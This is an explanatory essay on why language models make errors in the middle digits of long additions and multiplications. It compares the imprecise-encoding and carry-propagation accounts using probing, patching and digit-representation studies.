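# Why Language Models Get the Middle Digits Wrong: Imprecise Number Encodings or Failed Carries

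## Column arithmetic, number encodings and the two explanations

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. These models can add and multiply without a calculator, but they become unreliable with long numbers. They often get the first one or two digits and the last one or two right, but get one of the *middle digits* wrong. One explanation is that the model represents the numbers it is adding too imprecisely. Another is that it represents them well but fails to pass carries from column to column.

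Both explanations concern answers that a model writes directly, without intermediate working. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked for such answers with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." It tested 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and the accuracy of every model that worked without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of the errors when it was allowed to run code, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining failures came from runs in which it did not call the tool or miscopied the result. Written working also changes the task, since a model that has written down a carry can read it back. The prompt does not fully rule out such working, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models tested, can generate hidden reasoning before they answer. Researchers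 can rule it out more reliably in small open models, where they can inspect every token.

### Raw sums, carries and carry chains

The school method of addition sets the *operands* (the numbers being added) one above the other, units under units, and works from right to left. The digits in one column add up to that column's *raw sum*. To this the method adds whatever has come over from the column on the right, writes down the last digit of the total, and passes the rest, the *carry*, to the column on the left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, put the procedure into equations. Number the columns from 0 at the right, and let $r_k$ be the raw sum in column $k$, $c_k$ the carry that arrives there and $s_k$ the digit of the answer. Then

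$$s_k = (r_k + c_k) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{r_k + c_k}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the half-brackets round down. With two operands the carry is never more than 1, because no column total can exceed 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. With three operands it can reach 2.

In 2346 + 1452, the raw column sums from left to right are 3, 7, 9 and 8. None reaches 10, so nothing is carried and the answer is 3798. If the first number is 2348 instead, the units column adds up to 10, which leaves a 0 and carries a 1. That 1 brings the tens column to 10, which also leaves a 0 and carries a 1, so the hundreds digit goes from 7 to 8. The answer is now 3800, and changing one units digit has altered the hundreds digit, two columns away. Changing the hundreds digit of the original first number from 3 to 4 gives 2446 + 1452 = 3898. The hundreds digit of the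 answer again goes from 7 to 8, but without a carry.

The tens column determines whether a carry from the units column reaches the hundreds. When two numbers are added, a column with a raw sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, and one with a raw sum of 10 or more always does, whatever arrives from the right. A column with a raw sum of 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. A run of such columns is a *carry chain*. A carry into its right end changes every digit in the run. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so with random digits about one column in ten has a raw sum of 9, and two particular neighbouring columns both do in about one addition in a hundred.

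### Writing from the left

A person adding on paper writes the units digit first, but a language model writing 3800 starts with the 3. The next digit is 8 rather than 7 only because 48 + 52 reaches 100, so the model has to compute that carry internally before it has written anything for the tens or units. It has one pass through a fixed number of layers to do this, and it cannot go back and correct the digit afterwards.

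Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9, so a model that looks no further right than the tens column cannot determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4. The carry from 7 + 5 in the units column makes it 4. In general, each digit of the answer depends on the operand digits in its own column and can depend on those in every column to its right.

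### How numbers enter the model

Models read and write text as *tokens*, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and they split numbers in different ways. Mistral-7B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 give every digit its own token, so 2348 is four tokens. Llama-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 use groups of up to three digits. Bie and colleagues infer the same for Claude Opus 4.1, because Anthropic's token-counting service reports one more token for every three digits added. The GPT models group digits from the left, so 2348 becomes 234 and 8, 1452 becomes 145 and 2, and their sum, 3800, becomes 380 and 0. Such a model outputs the thousands, hundreds and tens digits in a single step, so it needs the carry from the units by that step.

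Older schemes were less regular. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how GPT-3's number tokens came from byte pair encoding, a compression method that merges frequent strings, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. A user can change the grouping with commas, since 2,348 splits into 2, the comma and 348. The scheme affects which errors a model makes, but either explanation could hold under any scheme. Much of the work on internal activations uses models that give each digit its own token, for a practical reason. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Shape of Addition* that they chose this scheme because the model then writes each digit of the answer in a separate step, and researchers can match the digit to the model's internal state at that step.

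Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Current language models are mostly *transformers*, networks built from a stack of layers, and every layer reads the vector at each token position and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a plain sum. After layer $\ell$,

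$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer have added. The attention part mainly moves information from one token position to another. The MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at a single position.

In a single-digit model, the 8 of 2348 and the 2 of 1452 enter at separate positions, and the model writes the hundreds digit at another. Attention has to move those digits, or something earlier layers computed from them, to that position. A digit could therefore be encoded precisely at its own position but imprecisely where the model writes the answer. Elhage and colleagues give a general reason to expect crowding in the residual stream. All layers communicate through it, and a single MLP layer typically has four times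 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They were writing about transformers in general and did not measure what happens to digits.

### What probes and patching can establish

Researchers use *probes* to test what information these vectors contain. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Baeumel and colleagues, for example, recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, while three models worked on sums of two three-digit numbers. They trained simple linear probes on 4,500 sums to predict each digit of the answer and tested them on 500 others. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten, so accuracy far above that on unseen sums shows that the vector contains information about the digit in a form a linear probe can read.

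A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, which is why Barez and colleagues class probing as a correlational method. The probe may also be detecting something other than what it was meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may succeed by detecting which word is present.

The same confusion can arise in arithmetic. Suppose researchers train a probe to read the carry into the hundreds column, but the vector contains only the raw sum of the tens column. With random digits, that sum determines the carry 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the tens digits add up to 9, and guessing "no carry" is right 55% of the time because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to 9 or less. The probe would score 95.5% without any information about the units digits, and its errors would fall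 on sums such as 2348 + 1452, where a carry chain runs from the units through the tens into the hundreds. Overall accuracy on carries therefore means little unless the researchers report these chain cases separately. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may store the carry in a form that a linear probe can't read.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. The common technique is *activation patching*, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a practical guide to it. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a similar prompt, overwrites one vector with the saved one, and looks for a change in the output. For example, the saved vectors might come from 2348 + 1452, which is 3800, and the altered run might be 2346 + 1452, which is 3798. Both answers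 begin with 3, so when the model reaches the hundreds digit, the two texts differ only in one units digit. If the patch turns the 7 into an 8, the patched vector contains something that depends on that units digit and is enough to change the result. Repeating the patch at every layer and position traces the route from the operand to the answer.

The third sum, 2446 + 1452, is a control. Using it as the source should also change the output from 7 to 8, but without a carry. If a vector produces this change from either source, it probably holds the hundreds digit of the answer in more or less finished form. If it produces the change only from 2348 + 1452, and is not located at the units digit itself, it may represent the carry.

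In these experiments, copying vectors from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree when a result needs two components at once, as a carry chain does. In 2348 + 1452 = 3800, the 8 needs a raw sum of 9 in the tens column and a carry from the units. Corrupting both columns might give 2336 + 1452 = 3788. Restoring only the units digit then makes the sum in effect 2338 + 1452 = 3790, and restoring only the tens digit makes it 2346 + 1452 = 3798. The hundreds digit stays at 7 both times, so an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither column matters. Corrupting either column alone in the intact sum changes the hundreds digit from 8 to 7, which shows that it depends on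 both.

Two more cautions from the same guide apply to arithmetic. A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, and only within the range of prompts tested. When a patch disrupts one component, other components sometimes partly compensate, making the disrupted one look less important than it is.

### The two explanations

On the **imprecise-encoding account**, errors arise because the model's internal vectors lose or blur operand digits. The model may add correctly but use the wrong numbers. A 3 is blurred, for example, when its vector lies so close to the vector for a 2 or a 4 that later layers process it as that digit. Researchers disagree about what a sharp encoding would look like. Baeumel and colleagues list earlier findings that models hold numbers digit by digit, along a line, or on a kind of helix. Much of that research set out to describe how models represent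 numbers, and the imprecise-encoding account repurposes it to explain wrong middle digits.

The **carry-propagation account** holds that the model encodes the operand digits accurately and makes errors because it does not pass carries far enough. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the model takes only one column to the right into account and guesses when that column's digits add up to 9. If so, the hundreds digit is at risk in all three example sums, where the tens digits add up to 9, but safe in 2366 + 1452 = 3818, where they add up to 11. If the errors came from imprecise encodings instead, the hundreds digit would be at risk in that sum too. Wen and colleagues propose a third explanation, the noisy-carry account, in which the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and sometimes rounds it wrongly.

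A single wrong answer rarely decides between lost digits and lost carries:

| Sum | Wrong answer | As a carry error | As a digit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2348 + 1452 = 3800 | 3700 | no carry reaches the hundreds | first operand held as 2248 |
| 2348 + 1452 = 3800 | 3790 | no carry leaves the units | first operand held as 2338 |
| 2346 + 1452 = 3798 | 3898 | a carry reaches the hundreds where none is due | first operand held as 2446 |

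In any column, dropping an incoming carry lowers the total by one unit of that column, and so does representing an operand digit there as one too low. Adding a carry that isn't needed raises the total by the same amount as representing a digit as one too high.

An encoding error can also prevent a carry. If the model encodes the 8 in 2348 as a 6, the units column never reaches 10, so no carry occurs and the answer is 3798. The hundreds digit is wrong because no carry reached it, but the carrying worked correctly on the digits it received. This is an encoding error by the definitions above, and we can identify it as one only by examining how the model represents the units digit internally.

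## Which digits of the answer go wrong

The clearest measurements of wrong middle digits come from multiplication. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply three- to five-digit numbers and measured accuracy at each position of the answer. Accuracy was above 95% at the first and last positions but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing. The drop was steepest for the longest numbers.

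The training examples contained only a problem and its answer, with spaces between the digits so that each digit was a separate token. Deng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, and went through the data 12 times. Their training sets ranged from 6,480 to 64,800 examples, and the accuracy curve was U-shaped at every size. Even the largest set covered at most 8% of the 810,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers and almost none of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

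### When the last digit is wrong too

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, found good first digits but poor last digits in models that had no special training in multiplication. They gave two sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, all released in 2023, two solved examples followed by a new problem. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured its confidence in the correct digit on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second test they supplied all the correct digits except the last. The results for products of two five-digit numbers were:

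| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the correct higher digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Each figure is an average over only ten problems, but the gap between first and last digits is large in all three models. The gap is much smaller for short numbers. When Llama 2-13B multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers, its confidence was 0.84 for the first digit and 0.78 for the last.

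The last digit ought to be the easiest, because it depends only on the units digits of the operands. In 592 × 392 = 232064, it is the 4 from 2 × 2. Both Llama 2 models produced that 4 in only about 20% of runs. Most often they ended the answer where the sixth digit should have been, so part of the failure was getting the answer's length wrong.

Failed carries cannot explain the rest, since no carry enters the units column. Losing the operands' units digits while reading them does not fully explain it either. Providing the correct higher digits of the answer more than tripled Llama 2-13B's confidence in the correct units digit, but would have helped little if the model had lost those operand digits. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs after a wrong digit and that this affects the digits that follow, but they did not test the idea.

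The two studies' results agree for the first digit but differ for the last. Training is the most likely reason for the difference, because the rule for the last digit is simple and a model trained on multiplication can learn it quickly. Gambardella and colleagues measured only the first and last digits, so their results do not show whether the middle digits were wrong even more often.

### Measurements in small models

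Researchers have since tracked individual digits in small transformers trained from scratch. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found that such a model learned the units digit and the top digit of a product much faster than the others. Two later studies used products of two four-digit numbers, which have up to eight digits.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model to multiply, using 80,800 examples. The model wrote each answer starting with the units digit. About 81% of its digits were right, but only about 1% of its complete answers were, because it never learned four of the middle digits. A 12-layer model did no better.

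*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) trained a six-layer model on a million examples, with digits in the usual order, top digit first. With a space token between digits, the best of three training runs got 89% of answers completely right. The model learned the digits from both ends inwards, and the remaining errors were mostly in the two central digits and almost always off by one. The only run without spaces got 1% of answers completely right, and its central digits never improved.

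The middle digits came last whether the model wrote from the right or from the left, so the writing order can't be the main cause of the dip. Order does affect accuracy, though. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, models that wrote the units first consistently did better, since they could use the digits they had already written. The success with spaces shows that the dip is not permanent. Deng and colleagues also put spaces between digits and still found only about 10% accuracy in the middle, but they used far fewer examples and adapted models already trained on ordinary text.

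None of these position-by-position results comes from a current frontier model. The closest recent evidence from pretrained models is about what kind of errors they make. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that when a small Qwen model multiplied numbers, the wrong digits in the low columns were usually correctly odd or even, while the wrong digits in the highest columns were usually off by one.

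### Why the middle of a product is harder

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one operand by every digit of the other. Number the columns from 0 at the right, as before. The product of the digit in column $i$ of one operand and the digit in column $j$ of the other belongs in column $i+j$ of the answer. When both operands have $n$ digits, the number of these digit products in column $k$ is

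$$\min(k+1,\; 2n-1-k).$$

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the number of digit products in each column rises from one in the units column (column 0) to four in column 3, then falls back to one in column 6. Column 7 has none, so the top digit of an eight-digit answer is just the carry from column 6. The product of two random digits averages 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, so the four products in column 3 add up to 81 on average before any carry. When two numbers are added, the digits in a column add up to only 9 on average before any carry.

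Carries are correspondingly large. The third row of this table comes from working through 9999 × 9999 column by column, which produces the largest possible carries. The last two rows show when the models learned each digit.

| Column of the answer | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest carry in | 9 | 18 | 27 | 35 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
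| Satariyan and colleagues, with spaces | first | second | third | last | last | third | second | first |
| Bai and colleagues | early | never | never | never | never | later | early | early |

Bai and colleagues' model learned the digits in order of the largest carry each column can receive, starting with the smallest. It first learned columns 0, 1 and 7, where the carry is at most 9, then column 2, and it never learned the columns where the carry can reach 18 or more. The number of digit products in each column fits this order less well, since column 6 has only one product but was never learned. The match with carry size is suggestive, but it comes from one kind of training. When Bai and colleagues also trained the model to predict each column's total, including the carry, it reached 99% accuracy and learned column 5 last, even though column 4 can receive the largest carry.

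A digit of the answer can also depend, through the carries, on every digit product to its right. By that count the first digit should be the hardest, because all 16 digit products can affect it, but a rough estimate usually gives it correctly. For example, the model could round 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 = 240000 and get the correct 2. Gambardella and colleagues think it likely that the models do something like this, though they did not look for it inside the network. In rare cases, a tiny change to the input changes the first digit. In their extreme example, the square of 31622776601683793319 begins with 9, but adding 1 to that number before squaring makes the first digit 1.

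The first digits of the operands are often not enough to estimate the first digit of the answer. In 93 × 47 = 4371, an example from Deng and colleagues, keeping only the first digits gives 90 × 40 = 3600, which starts with the wrong digit, while rounding gives 90 × 50 = 4500, which starts with the right one. Two three-digit numbers that both begin with 5 can have a product anywhere from 250,000 to 358,801, so the answer may begin with 2 or 3. Models that get the first digit right more than 95% of the time must therefore also use some of the later operand digits.

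Deng and colleagues measured how many operand digits are needed to get each digit of the product right. They kept a few operand digits, set the rest to zero, multiplied, and counted how often each digit of the result was correct. Two operand digits are always enough for the units digit and often enough for the first digit, but the middle digits require many more. Deng and colleagues conclude that models first learn rules that use few input digits and add more complicated ones only as training continues. Satariyan and colleagues' model learned the digits from the outside in, which fits this conclusion.

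*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on computing the middle bit of a binary product. A simplified transformer, in which each attention head reads only one position at a time, cannot compute this bit for numbers of every length without writing down intermediate steps, and the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change a given bit of the answer if they were flipped one at a time. This number is especially high for the middle bits of a product. Real attention can combine many positions, so the proof does not apply directly to language models. However, Amiri and colleagues found the same dip in accuracy in an ordinary small transformer trained on 12-digit multiplication, which predicted the digits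 at both ends exactly and was much less accurate in the middle.

### Sums have a plateau

Addition is different, because the chance of a carry hardly changes from one column to the next. Consider the $k$ columns to the right of column $k$. The operand digits there form two random numbers between 0 and $10^k-1$, and a carry enters column $k$ when their total is at least $10^k$. Replacing every digit $d$ with $9-d$ turns each total above $10^k-1$ into one equally far below it, so totals above and below that value are equally common. The total is exactly $10^k-1$ with probability $10^{-k}$, and in that case there is no carry. Therefore

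$$P(\text{carry into column } k) = \frac{1-10^{-k}}{2}.$$

When two numbers with random digits are added, the probability of a carry into a column is 0 for the units, 0.45 for the tens, 0.495 for the hundreds, 0.4995 for the thousands and almost exactly one half after that. A model that ignored every carry would get the units digit right every time, the tens digit 55% of the time and each interior digit further left about 50% of the time.

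The same calculation applies to the proposal by Baeumel and colleagues that a model looks only one column to the right. If the model always treats a raw sum of 9 in that column as producing no carry, it makes no errors in the units or tens. The error rate is 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% in the hundreds, 4.95% in the thousands and nearly 5% in the interior columns further left. Accuracy does not recover towards the left end, because the leading digits also depend on carries from their right.

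Distant digits matter far less in a sum than in a product. An operand digit $j$ columns to the right can change a digit of the answer only if all $j-1$ columns between them have raw sums of 9, which has probability $10^{-(j-1)}$. More generally, Amiri and colleagues say that the sensitivity of each digit of a sum grows very slowly with the length of the numbers, and that transformers can output those digits in parallel more accurately than the digits of a product.

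Large models' errors on addition problems also show no peak in the middle digits. Bie and colleagues looked at close carries, which are columns that sum to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, and so just miss or just make a carry. The errors there largely fitted a model in which each close carry fails independently with the same probability. If that is right, the first error from the left is most likely at the first close carry and steadily less likely at each later one. Errors counted in this way are most common near the beginning of the answer. Wen and colleagues found that the interior positions behave alike in sums of three ten-digit numbers, and they analysed the end positions separately.

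Bie and colleagues call an answer misaligned if it fits the operands added with one of them shifted sideways, as if the second number had been written one column too far to the right. Such an answer is usually wrong from its first digit. Most of the mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this type, while most of Claude Opus 4.1's involved close carries. Tokenization can also make particular positions unreliable. Bie and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse, who found that GPT-4's addition errors depended on position rather than on the difficulty of the problem, and that grouping the digits from the right with separators improved its accuracy.

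The description "right at the ends, wrong in the middle" fits products from models trained on multiplication. Models without this training may get the last digit of a product wrong, and in long sums, almost any digit to the left of the tens can be wrong.

### Why a dip does not decide between the explanations

Imprecise operand encodings would produce the dip in multiplication. Take 5176 × 9739 = 50409064, and suppose the model represents the units digit of the first operand as 7 instead of 6. The answer becomes 50418803, in which the first three digits are still correct and the other five are wrong. If the model instead represents the thousands digit as 6 instead of 5, the answer becomes 60148064, in which the last three digits are correct. Only the two central digits, in columns 3 and 4, are wrong in both answers.

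If each operand digit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the two digits that determine the units digit of the answer are both correct 90% of the time. The digit in column 3 depends on all eight operand digits, which are all correct only 66% of the time. The first digit of the answer also depends on all eight, but small errors in the later operand digits rarely change it.

Failed carries would also produce a dip. If a model calculated each carry from the digit products one column to the right, but ignored the carry into that column, it would leave out up to a tenth of the largest carry the table shows for that column. The error would be zero for the carry into column 1, at most 0.8 for column 2, at most 3.5 for column 5, and at most 1.8 for column 7. The worst errors would therefore be somewhat left of centre. The first digit could still be wrong, but the model could correct it with a rough estimate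 of the answer's size.

Both explanations predict low accuracy in the middle of a product because the middle columns combine many operand digits and receive the largest carries. The units digit of a sum better distinguishes the explanations, because failed carries cannot affect it, whereas imprecise encodings would make it wrong almost as often as any other digit. Both explanations predict that errors are about equally common in every interior column of a sum, so a test there has to compare sums in which a given column depends on a distant carry with sums in which it does not.

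## The case for imprecise operand encodings

The imprecise-encoding account needs separate evidence, because lower accuracy on the middle digits of a product does not show that a model has lost operand digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, come closest to stating the account directly. They noticed that when a model adds several numbers, its wrong answers often look as if it had misread one digit of the input. Most of the other evidence comes from research on how models represent numbers, which did not focus on middle digits.

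### Three places where a model could lose a digit

A model could lose an operand digit when it embeds a token, merges several tokens into one vector, or moves the digits to the position where it writes the answer.

A token's *embedding* is the vector that the model looks up for it before the first layer. Llama-3 has a single token for 592, so everything its later layers receive about that number comes from one embedding. If that embedding is too similar to the one for 582, the model has lost the tens digit before the first layer. A model with one token per digit is very unlikely to confuse digits, because it only has to distinguish ten embeddings in a space of thousands of dimensions, and all ten digits appear constantly in its training data. Such models still get middle digits wrong, including the ones Deng and colleagues trained, so imprecise embeddings can't be the general explanation.

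When a number takes up several tokens, a model may merge its digits into one vector. If it reads 5176 as four tokens, for example, it may gather all four digits in the vector at the position of the 6, which then has to preserve each digit and its place value. Bie and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT models rises and falls periodically as the operands get longer, and they traced these tokenization errors to misalignment. In such errors, the digits may be intact while their place values are wrong.

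Attention has to move many more operand digits to the answer position for a middle digit of a product than for a digit of a sum. If each digit is encoded less precisely as more are packed into one vector, the middle digits of the product will have the most errors.

"Imprecise" here means that the vector for a digit varies with the surrounding digits and words, not that it varies randomly. A network with no random elements produces the same vectors every time it receives the same prompt. The account requires the variation with context to be large enough that later layers process one digit as another.

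### A rough size and an exact last digit

A model could also represent numbers in a way that preserves the first and last digits but loses the middle ones. Suppose it keeps an estimate of each number's size and the number's remainder when divided by $10^m$, which is its last $m$ digits. This is enough to estimate the size of a product and find its last $m$ digits, because those digits depend only on the last $m$ digits of the operands, and the relative errors of the two size estimates roughly add up.

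Let the correct answer be $N$, with $n$ digits, and let the estimate have a relative error of at most $e$. The answer then lies in a range about $2eN$ wide. Numbers with the right last $m$ digits occur once in every $10^m$, so the number of candidates is about

$$\frac{2eN}{10^m}.$$

The estimate fixes roughly the first $\log_{10}(1/e)$ digits, which is two digits for an error of 1% and three for an error of 0.1%. The remainder fixes the last $m$. About

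$$n - \log_{10}(1/e) - m$$

digits in between are undetermined, and each digit added to the answer adds one more.

In 592 × 392 = 232064, let the model know the size of the product to within 1% and its last digit. The range runs from 229,744 to 234,384, and 465 numbers in it end in 4, close to the 464 that the formula gives. If all 465 are equally likely, a model that always chose the most common digit at each position would do this well:

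| Digit of the answer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best guess being right | 100% | 94% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 100% |

This resembles the U-shaped accuracy Deng and colleagues measured, including the steeper dip for longer numbers. A model without the remainder would get the first digits right and the last ones wrong, like the models Gambardella and colleagues tested. But different values of $e$ and $m$ can fit many accuracy patterns, so a good fit is weak evidence unless someone measures both values inside the model.

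To narrow the answer to a single candidate, the model would need either the last digit and an estimate accurate to about 0.002%, or the last four digits and an estimate accurate to 1%.

Applying the same calculation to the operands complicates the case for imprecise encodings. Suppose the model encodes 592 to within 0.5% and also encodes its last digit. The only number between about 589 and 595 that ends in 2 is 592. The same reasoning identifies 392. The model therefore has enough information to determine both operands exactly, and it loses the middle of the product only because it multiplies the sizes and the last digits separately. Longer operands do lose digits. For 5176 × 9739, the same precision and a known last digit leave five candidates for the first operand and nine for the second, or 45 possible pairs.

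Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway computes a rough answer, another determines the last digit precisely, and the two combine to give 95. The method works for a sum this small. Any estimate between 91 and 99 is enough to pick out 95, since the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The estimate also takes care of the carry, because without the carry the answer would be 85.

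Other researchers have found both ingredients in open models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which plays a strong causal role in addition and subtraction. A helix rises steadily as it turns, so it can represent size along its length and remainders around its turns. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes circles in Llama 3.1 8B on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. The model adds on each circle separately, and Goodfire tested whether it uses the circles by steering its activations along all of them at once. Together, these three circles determine only the last digit, which corresponds to $m = 1$. Bolton and colleagues found that when a small Qwen model got a low digit of a product wrong, the digit usually still had the right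 parity, which would make sense if the circle of period 2 were the most reliable.

None of these researchers proposed that the combination explains wrong middle digits in long products, and their evidence mostly concerns how models compute an answer. Anthropic's example does not show that Claude lost any digit of 36 or 59. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

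The two-part scheme does not easily explain the errors of better-trained models. It predicts that central digits are close to random, but the remaining errors in Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication model were almost always off by one. It also gives no special importance to close carries, which account for most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes in long sums. The scheme may better describe a model that has just begun to learn multiplication than one that has nearly mastered it.

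### Why a model might blur large numbers

The scheme assumes that errors in a number's size are proportional to that size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found a geometry inside models that could produce such errors. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can perceive between two quantities is proportional to the size of the quantities.

Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 into short sentences, gave them to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured the distances between the resulting vectors. In all 16 layers of the upper half of both models, these distances followed the differences between the logarithms of the numbers more closely than the differences between the numbers. Where the fit was best in Llama, the logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and the linear differences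 explained 14% to 32%. On a logarithmic scale, 592 and 593 are about 400 times closer together than 1 and 2.

Training data may explain why models encode large numbers less precisely. In six million whole numbers that Cacioli extracted from web text, small numbers were far more common than large ones. A network with limited capacity to represent numbers would gain most by separating the common ones clearly and crowding the rare ones together. Cacioli did not train models on different data to test this, so the link is only a correlation.

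The compressed scale matched Llama's behaviour on some questions. Asked to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 75% of the time when they differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimated Llama's threshold for telling two quantities apart at a difference of about 20%, with a confidence interval of 4% to 36%. Estimating a product to within 20% would not reliably determine even its first digit. For 592 × 392, it would leave about 9,300 possible answers with the last digit known.

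Llama must have something more precise to work with, because it got 99.9% of comparisons right when both numbers were in ordinary digits. Cacioli's distances also can't show whether the model separates 592 from 593 or from 582, because every test number above 9 except 15 ended in zero. Cacioli did check whether the number of digits explained the distances, and found that it accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation, compared with 55% to 63% for logarithmic size. But that check can't detect differences between numbers of the same length, such as 592 and 582. Vectors can have a compressed overall layout and still contain a precise record of every digit.

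Cacioli also shifted Llama's activations along the direction that represents size and measured the effect on comparisons. In layer 5, the shift had about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction, but in layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Even in layer 5 the change was only 2.8 percentage points, and Cacioli did not run the test on sums or products.

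Encoding precision is different from *floating-point precision*, the number of significant bits with which a computer stores each component of a vector. Two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 11 significant bits, and BF16, with 8. Between 512 and 1024, a BF16 component can hold only multiples of 4, so 593 rounds to 592, while FP16 can hold both numbers exactly. But a model has thousands of components in each vector and can store the hundreds, tens and units separately, so coarse rounding does not force it to lose a digit. When Cacioli compared the two formats, the results correlated at 0.9999 or better in all 16 layers, so rounding is unlikely to have created the logarithmic layout. The comparison used too few numbers to exclude small effects on particular digits.

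### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva looked for the individual digits. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2000 and recorded the vector at the last token of each number. For each digit position, they trained a probe to map this vector to a point on a circle. In base $b$, the digit $t$ belongs at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right),$$

so in base 10 neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if the probes got every digit right.

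In base 10, the probes recovered the complete number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers 3 and up. In most other bases, they succeeded at most 20% of the time. A probe that used a single circle for all 2,000 values, with neighbouring numbers only 0.18 degrees apart, succeeded less than 1% of the time. These models therefore represent the tens and hundreds as separate digits, which the scheme of size and last digit leaves out. Llama does this even though it has a single token for each number up to 999. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise studied Llama 3 and OLMo 2 because their tokens contain several digits, so any digit-by-digit processing must come from the model's internal structure.

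To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers correctly. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the vector that lay in the plane of one digit's circle. This moves the digit five steps, to the opposite side of the circle, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They also scaled up the reversed part as far as they could before the model stopped producing numbers. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of its answers were at least close, for example with the altered digit off by one. A random number would match the intended one 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect the output. But the low rate of exact matches means that the model may also represent the number in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

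They suggest that models may represent numbers as digits because digits are less sensitive to noise. If a model stores 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error can turn it into 121. On a digit circle, an error of 1% of a full turn is 3.6 degrees, and the nearest digit is still the right one until the error exceeds 18 degrees. A larger error would usually produce a neighbouring digit.

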